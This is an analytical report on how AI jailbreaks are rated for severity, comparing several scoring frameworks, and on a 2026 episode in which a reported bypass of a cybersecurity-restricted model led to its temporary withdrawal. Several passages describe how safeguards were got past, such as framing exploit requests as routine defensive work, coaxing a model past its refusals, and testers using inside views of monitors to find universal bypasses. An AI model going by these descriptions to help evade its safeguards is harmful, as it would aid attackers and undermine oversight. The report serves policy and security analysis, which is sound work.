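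Microsoft applies the same reasoning to poisoned models, which an attacker has corrupted during training. It rates the flaw Critical if the model's output goes directly to other users and Low if only the attacker sees it. This makes sense for a poisoned model because the people at risk are the ones who read its answers, whereas the victim of a policy bypass may never have used the service.

### 0DIN's two scores

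0DIN buys bypasses from many finders and has to rank them against each other. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* does this with a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the bypass affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, for "retargetability", is the share of test subjects on which the technique works, and is zero if the technique can't be moved from one subject to another. FD, for "fidelity", is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a bypass affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality. The four terms contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2.0 and 2.4 points, for a score of 6.95.

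0DIN measures quality with five standard tests. Two concern illegal drugs, one a nerve agent, one anthrax and one the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel. For the first four, software checks the answer for details that real instructions would contain, and a bypass must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty. For the novel, the software measures how much of the text the model reproduced, and the threshold is 80%. The bypass must also work on at least one model from a company other than xAI, Mistral or Cohere, whose models 0DIN considers too willing to break content rules. In *JEF Framework Expansion*, Thal (2026) reported seven active scoring modules, including one for genetic manipulation.

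AVID's record of a drug-related bypass, which came from 0DIN, includes scores that it does not define. These tests probably explain them. If 0DIN used a checklist of eleven details, GPT-4o's score of 73 means its answer contained eight of them, or about 73%, and the score does not measure how often the bypass worked.

JEF's formula has no term for the danger of the output, although 0DIN lists it among the things JEF ranks. If 0DIN tests six vendors and fifteen models, the most it counts, a bypass that extracts flawless anthrax instructions from one model scores 3.5, while one that makes all fifteen recite the Harry Potter chapter scores 7.0. Both scores assume that the bypass works on no other subject.

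0DIN rates danger on a separate scale, the *Social Impact Score (SIS)*, which has five levels, from minor nuisances at Level 1 to weapons of mass destruction at Level 5. The AVID record is labelled "Significant Risk", which is Level 3 and includes instructions for making recreational drugs. Readers need both scores, and they need to know which version of the SIS was used, because 0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed* describes it as running from 1 to 10.

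### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework in July 2026, after a reported bypass led the American government to restrict Fable 5. Quartz names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on the framework. Anthropic wants to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing a bypass, and expects a shared standard to help developers sort new reports.

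The framework has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A rater scores the bypass on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is uplift, measured against the tools and information that attackers already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
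- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. According to Resilient Cyber, a bypass that works on the first or second try scores high and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
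- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder is keeping confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A bypass might produce code that impresses professional hackers but take an expert in language models to use, or the reverse. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain rating if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the correct ones.

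The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is 0, the bypass is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it because the provider has no quick mitigation, because the bypass becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or because a single output is alarming, such as one that reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software.

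Adding scores to get an exponential scale makes sense if each point stands for a multiple, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. A bypass with no capability gain would then multiply the whole risk by zero. No sum of points can represent that, so the framework needs a separate rule for it. The other axes don't need one, because a narrow or obscure technique can still do some harm.

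Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging library. In two of its three hypothetical scenarios, a bypass lets a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could. Those two scenarios get the more severe ratings. In the third, someone uses a bypass to make a present-day model find the same flaw, which every scanner now detects. The capability gain is 0, so the rating is CJS-0, although the model has done essentially the same thing in all three scenarios.

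*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless SQL injection demonstration, like those in common tutorials, as CJS-0.

### One bypass on every scale

A hypothetical bypass works on two models from one provider. Anyone can use it on the provider's website without an account, and it succeeds on the first or second try. It produces expert-level help with many kinds of cyberattack, which no other available tool offers. It also works on three of 0DIN's five test subjects (the two drugs and the novel), with answers of 80% quality. The technique is already on a public forum, and it exposes no other user's data.

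| Scale | Rating | Rating after free tools offer the same help | What mainly determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 0.0 or 5.3 | Unchanged | Whether a broken usage rule is a loss of integrity |
| CVSS 4.0 | 0.0 or 6.9 | Unchanged | The same question |
| Microsoft | Content-related issue, no severity | Unchanged | No other user's data or privileges are affected |
| 0DIN, JEF | 4.8 out of 10 | Unchanged | The bypass affects only one vendor |
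| 0DIN, Social Impact Score | Probably Level 4 of 5 | Probably unchanged | The harm that the content could enable |
| Anthropic, CJS | CJS-4, Critical | CJS-0, Informational | Capability gain |

The JEF score assumes that 0DIN tests six vendors and fifteen models. If the bypass worked on all of them, its score would rise from 4.8 to 8.2. That would give no reason to change its CJS level, because Anthropic measures breadth by kinds of attack, while 0DIN measures it partly by vendors. The number of vendors affected matters to someone buying bypasses to protect many companies, but for a provider deciding what to do about its own model, it matters mainly for deciding whom to warn.

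Ratings on these scales cannot be converted into one another because the scales measure different things. CJS comes closest to measuring the harm a bypass makes possible, because it alone compares the output with what an attacker could get elsewhere. That comparison is the hardest part of the rating to check, and most objections to the framework concern it.

### A baseline that moves

As other models improve, the capability gain from a given bypass shrinks, so its rating can fall from Critical to Informational without any action by the provider. Anthropic intends this. If every scanner can find a flaw, an attacker has no need to trick a chat service into finding it, and staff would waste their time blocking the bypass.

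A CJS level is therefore true only on the day of the assessment. An old advisory that lists one could mislead readers, as could an old claim that a bypass works. The draft sets no schedule for repeating assessments. A published level would be more useful with a date and a list of the tools the rater compared, so that others could check whether the comparison still held.

The choice of baseline can also hide harm that several providers cause together. Suppose two companies release models with the same new ability to write exploits, and finders bypass both in the same week. Each company can point to the other's model as a widely available alternative and score its own capability gain as 0, yet attackers have an ability they lacked a week earlier. Raters could avoid this by comparing each bypass with the tools available before either release, but the draft does not include this instruction.

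The rule for zero makes this choice matter more. A public, easy and broad bypass with a capability gain of 0 is rated CJS-0. If the rater instead treats a small advantage as a gain of 1, the other three scores count in full and could raise the rating several levels.

The sources also disagree about whose abilities should count. Anthropic reserves its top capability scores for output that is useful to experts, not just novices. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, calls a capability significantly dangerous when it expands who can achieve a harmful outcome, or substantially increases the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm. On that view, a bypass that lets ten thousand amateurs do what only experts could do before is very serious, even if it teaches experts nothing. Under Anthropic's rubric, the same bypass might get a middling score for capability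 gain. Mitchell reports that the framework does take account of a large reduction in the expertise, time or resources needed for an attack, so the two views may be closer than the description of the capability-gain score suggests.

### Who is able to judge a bypass

To score capability gain, someone has to read the forbidden answers, decide whether they would work and know what skilled attackers can already do. Far more people can do this for an exploit than for a biological protocol, since they can run an exploit on an isolated computer.

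Automated marking reduces the need for experts, because an expert writes 0DIN's checklist once and software can then apply it to thousands of answers. But the software only checks for expected details and does not test whether the instructions as a whole would work. 0DIN had to design its fentanyl test so that an answer cannot pass just by mentioning a few relevant names and listing generic laboratory supplies. The checklist is itself sensitive, like the questions in the biology bounties.

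*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, combines the two approaches by using a group of language models, calibrated against answers that people had labelled, to mark the answers. Each answer gets two ratings, "legitimization" and "enablement", which, judging by their names, seem to separate endorsing a harmful aim from helping someone achieve it. The researchers publish their methods but withhold operational details that could help attackers, and they allow controlled independent review. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of dangerous expertise. However, the benchmark compares whole systems, eight in this first version, and does not rate individual bypasses for urgency.

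### Who should do the rating

Anthropic would often be rating bypasses of its own models, and it has a reason to prefer low ratings because high ones could alarm customers and regulators. The framework's emphasis on capability gain also suits Anthropic's position in the dispute that prompted it. The company had argued that weaker, widely available models could do what the reported bypass made Fable 5 do. If that is correct, the bypass would receive the lowest level on the CJS scale. Capability gain still belongs in any sensible measure of harm, but Anthropic's interest in the result is a good reason for somebody else to check the scores.

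Resilient Cyber argues that any framework owned by the companies it assesses will lack credibility, and would prefer to move the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), then at version 0.8, which covers a broader range of flaws in AI systems but concentrates at first on agents. The commentary's author is a founding member of AIVSS and acknowledges the bias. Anthropic is also represented among the founders, so the two projects need not be rivals.

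Software makers often rate their own flaws too, but outsiders can test those ratings more easily than a chat provider's. Anthropic's rule lets raters raise the calculated level but not lower it, which offers some protection against pressure to play down a finding. Raters can still play it down by giving low scores on the axes used to calculate the level.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington research organisation published four days before Anthropic announced its plan, would give the job to the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, and the NSA would reproduce each reported bypass, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes:

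- universality, from a single prompt to many prompts across several subjects;
- depth, from one exchange to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent;
- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the content is and whether it was already available;
- diffusion, from one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can find online.

The government would then match its response to the rating, from a patch to cutting off public access. These axes resemble Anthropic's, except that depth replaces ease of weaponization. Two organisations with different interests chose similar factors, which is mild evidence that the factors are sensible. Government raters would have access to classified knowledge of what attackers can do, and they would have no product to protect. They might still overrate a bypass out of caution, or because another part of the government had already acted on it. Outsiders would find it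 hard to challenge a rating that relied on secret evidence.

Raters will know less about a technique's discoverability than the scale requires. If a trusted finder reports a technique confidentially, it scores 0 for discoverability, but criminals may have found it too and kept it secret. The score reflects only the technique's known availability, so it may understate how widely available the technique is.

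### What the CJS framework leaves out

The CJS framework covers only cyberattacks, so a bypass that produces instructions for a biological weapon has no CJS level. The framework could apply to the malware and perhaps some of the phishing that CERT/CC lists among the harms of Time Bandit, but not to the weapons or drugs.

The four axes are not specific to computers, so Anthropic or others could write versions for other subjects, though the baseline would be harder to set. A rater can run a public scanner on a piece of software and see what it finds, but has no comparably safe way to measure what an amateur biologist could already do with a library and a search engine. CNAS avoids separate scales by having raters judge the danger of the content directly, which makes its standard vaguer.

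The framework also does not account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent with access to a company's production systems. CVSS lets organisations adjust a base score for their own circumstances, and a CJS level could work the same way. Resilient Cyber doubts that this would help much, because most organisations never adjusted their CVSS scores.

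### Uptake since July

The draft framework showed few public signs of adoption by early December 2026. Helping to draft it did not commit a company to using it, and Microsoft's published classification still assigns no severity to an ordinary bypass. CERT/CC revised its Time Bandit notice on 27 July, weeks after Anthropic released the draft, but added no severity rating. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October, uses its own two ratings.

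This may be partly because the framework is unfinished. Anthropic called it an early draft and asked for criticism, so other providers have little reason to publish levels on a scale that might change. But the delay makes ratings harder to compare. Resilient Cyber warned in July that the worst outcome would be a separate scale for every laboratory and regulator, as in software before CVSS, which would leave security teams to translate between them. A team that received the imaginary bypass above would already have to reconcile "Critical", "4.8" and a missing rating.

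## The bypass report that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

Anthropic drafted its severity scale after the US government forced two of its models off the market over a single bypass report. The people who had seen the evidence mostly agreed about what the model had done, but disagreed about whether it was dangerous and whether it counted as a bypass.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, meant for the general public, had classifiers that blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive use. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and officials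 had not objected.

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

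Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

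The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs an export licence (Harvard Law Review). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter in News Times (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

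Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to approved organisations, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes as roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

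### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's paper was private, so most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic and from outsiders who saw it or discussed it with reporters. According to Anthropic, the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, read the paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with flaws that already had CVE identifiers and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request but complied with one framed as ordinary defensive work. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into working scripts.

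The planted flaws make this a better test than published flaws alone, because a published flaw and its fix may have been in a model's training data. Finding either kind doesn't show that the bypassed model could find an unknown flaw in well-defended software, which would be far more useful to an attacker.

Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit, while Moussouris describes scripts that test whether a patch works. These may be the same thing, because a common way to test a patch is to trigger the flaw and see whether it still does harm. A script that does this will also work against any unpatched machine.

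Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs. GeekWire cites him among the experts who questioned how serious the finding was.

There is good evidence that the bypass worked on the version then running, because Anthropic accepted that it did despite having strong reason not to. None of these accounts includes a success rate or describes an attack on a real system.

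Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) shows that reporters had identified Amazon's researchers as the finders by 13 June. Amazon has said little in public, and a spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. According to Nolan, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. That would make the report a response to an official request rather than a complaint about a business partner.

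Amazon had a lot to lose by damaging Anthropic, because it is a major investor in the company and supplies much of its computing. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's quarterly profit, announced in July, included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its Anthropic investments. This stake makes it less likely that Amazon exaggerated the finding for gain. But Amazon also runs a cloud business whose customers would suffer if attackers got better tools, which is a reason to report even a doubtful risk.

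### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest early defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a bypass of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon.

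Sacks argues from what the safeguards were protecting, while Anthropic argues from what the researchers obtained. A technique that bypasses a very capable model's safeguards may be able to produce worse output than it did at first. However, a user who gets only as far as Anthropic's safety margin has probably reached nothing harmful. Sacks's reading would need evidence that the same technique can get help with a much harder attack, and no public description of the paper includes such a result.

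Semafor reported another concern, about China, which other outlets relay in two versions. In Nolan's version, officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Amazon's bypass. In the Tom's Hardware version, they suspected that such a group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The second suspicion would be just as worrying without the bypass, and it would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users had fewer safeguards to get around. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic says the White House did not raise it in their conversations about the bypass.

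In July, House members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to S&P Global (2026), he said "It wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. An editor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, complained that the suspension had produced "some vague government analysis with zero public details".

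The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, it had designated the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Anthropic was contesting the designation in court. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind it. The public evidence does not establish the motive. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks after the order, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. Both facts fit Sacks's claim that officials wanted a repair, but the earlier dispute may still have made them quicker to act.

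### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had done nothing other models couldn't do. On the day of the order, Anthropic described the flaws as few, minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without a bypass. By 30 June, it had tested this more widely and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It tried at least eight models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration code.

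This is direct evidence that the outputs in Amazon's paper gave an attacker no uplift. Inventing the claim would also have been risky, because Amazon and the government had the paper and could run the same comparison.

Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts or say how much guidance the weaker models received. A flaw is much easier to find when somebody has already picked out the file that contains it. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's paper, so it shows that these outputs were ordinary but does not show what the technique could have produced against a harder target. Anthropic also makes the broader claim that the technique exposed no cyber abilities unique to Mythos-level models. A convincing test would apply the technique to tasks that only those models can do, but Anthropic describes none.

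An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set. That may be true, but it does not answer Anthropic's comparison of what each model did on the same task, because the official was comparing the most that each model could do.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in a mild reading of the report, because the order had cut off a product that it said hundreds of millions of people used. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

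### Moussouris's reading of the paper

Moussouris disputes that the finding was a bypass at all. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and in her view Fable 5 had helped with that work. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Fable 5's refusal of the direct request counts against part of this, because it means the researchers did get past a safeguard. Anthropic itself classes the result as a minor jailbreak, but it also says the work lay in the safety margin. If so, the model produced nothing dangerous even though the safeguard failed.

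Few outsiders were better qualified to judge the paper than Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose to show her the paper, though she says the company is not paying her. Her own company sells help with managing vulnerabilities. She had also spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work from an international export-control agreement, so she already had a firm opinion about export controls when this order was issued.

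Hundreds of executives and technical leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to the SANS Institute. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The letter is good evidence of how much security professionals value these models, but it provides no evidence about what Amazon found.

### Pliny the Liberator's separate claim

Shortly after Fable 5's release, someone using the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator announced that they had found a different bypass. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

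Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, which is plausible because the service reroutes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It said the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, publicly available information. It accepted that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing past its own refusals, which it called a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. But it said the classifiers, which run separately, had not been defeated, and that a review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had got past them to obtain truly dangerous content.

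The two claims concern different safeguards. According to Anthropic, Pliny overcame the model's learned refusals but was still subject to the classifiers. Amazon's researchers made a request that the classifiers should have blocked but did not. Screenshots are also weaker evidence than a paper that the provider has examined and accepted.

Anthropic defined "jailbreak" more strictly in Pliny's case than it later did in Amazon's. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass gave no such help, but at the end of June Anthropic still called it a minor jailbreak. The later usage is better because it separates whether a safeguard failed from how much harm the failure made possible.

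Amazon's finding and Pliny's claim are easy to confuse. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". That is true of Amazon's finding if the restriction includes the safety margin. Whether it is true of Pliny's claim depends on outputs whose origin Anthropic disputes.

### What a 99% block rate shows

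Anthropic's fix was the new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's paper in over 99% of cases. This is reasonable evidence that someone who repeats Amazon's approach will now nearly always fail. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many attempts it made and how often the technique worked before the change.

The remaining fraction of a percent could still matter to an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts. Anthropic says that in these few cases the model may give information without enough detail to help an attacker. If so, repeated attempts would gain little. But someone would have to read the answers to know that, and Anthropic does not describe how it judged them.

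The figure also covers only one technique, and Anthropic gives no rate for variants or for an attacker who adapts to the new classifier. Variants are especially hard to block here because the requests resemble ordinary software maintenance, so a classifier broad enough to catch them all will also block legitimate programming work. The extra false alarms suggest that Anthropic broadened the classifier somewhat, but it did not say by how much false alarms increased.

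Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic was able to do something about the reported technique, but this did weaken the model for defence, as she had predicted. In July, she was still criticising "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which may also refuse them. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the new classifier hardly changes what help an attacker can get with this kind of task, even from Anthropic. Its practical value is in making Fable 5's safeguards more consistent, which would matter if a similar technique could give access to more dangerous abilities.

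Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government acted. But this is Anthropic's account of their opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a particular gap.

The end of the suspension does not independently prove that the repair worked. Lutnick withdrew the controls after an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and his statement did not mention a block rate. Besides the classifier, Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks proactively, collaborate with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Outsiders cannot tell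 how much each of these influenced the decision to lift the controls.

### The universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was offline, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the safeguards of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal bypasses for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The bypassed model appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of offensive hacking.

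Unlike real attackers, AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of the rules and each classifier decision as it happened. An ordinary user would probably have needed much longer to find the bypasses. OpenAI reproduced the reported bypasses and had worked to mitigate each of them by launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
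|---|---|---|
| Finder | Amazon researchers | AISI, working with OpenAI |
| Finder's access | No special access reported | Inside view of the safeguards |
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal within cybersecurity |
| What the bypass produced | Simple flaws and one demonstration | Long tasks, including exploit development |
| Timing | Days after public release | Before general release |
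| Government's action | Export controls on a released model | Request for a limited first release |
| Outcome | Offline for almost three weeks | General release about two weeks after the preview |

The evidence against GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly more serious in both breadth and output. OpenAI, like Anthropic, worries most about universal bypasses, because a damaging cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, more than narrow bypasses could practically cover. By this reasoning, the universal bypasses AISI found were more worrying than Amazon's narrow one.

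OpenAI also tested one universal bypass from its automated attacks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the bypass and 83.6% without it, so the bypass barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further mitigation. These results are more informative than Anthropic's 99% figure because they include the success rate before and after the change and show what the attacker would have gained. They still cover only one attack, and AISI expects more bypasses, so a success rate of zero on a known bypass is little evidence about the next one.

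The two disclosure processes differed more than the findings alone would explain. AISI reported to OpenAI over several rounds, and OpenAI could make changes before releasing the model to the public. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations, on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Anthropic had only hours to respond to a disputed finding about a model already in public use. That was enough time to withdraw Fable 5, but not to train and test a new classifier.

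Officials might say that the models also differed, though the gap may not have been large. An official had called Mythos-level ability the threshold for concern, and OpenAI did not place GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest risk level in its own framework. But according to Cyprus Mail (2026), OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier model in Anthropic's restricted line, on one hacking benchmark. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if given initial access.

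The contrast is sharper with GPT-5.5, for which AISI had developed a universal bypass in six hours, according to The Decoder. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. GPT-5.5 was nonetheless publicly available in June, when Anthropic used it to show that Fable 5's answers were not unusual.

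These cases support Anthropic's argument that nobody could consistently apply a rule of recalling every bypassed model, but they do not show that a government should never recall one. A universal bypass of a released model, with tests showing dangerous output unavailable elsewhere, would have been a much stronger basis for the June order than anything publicly known about Amazon's report.
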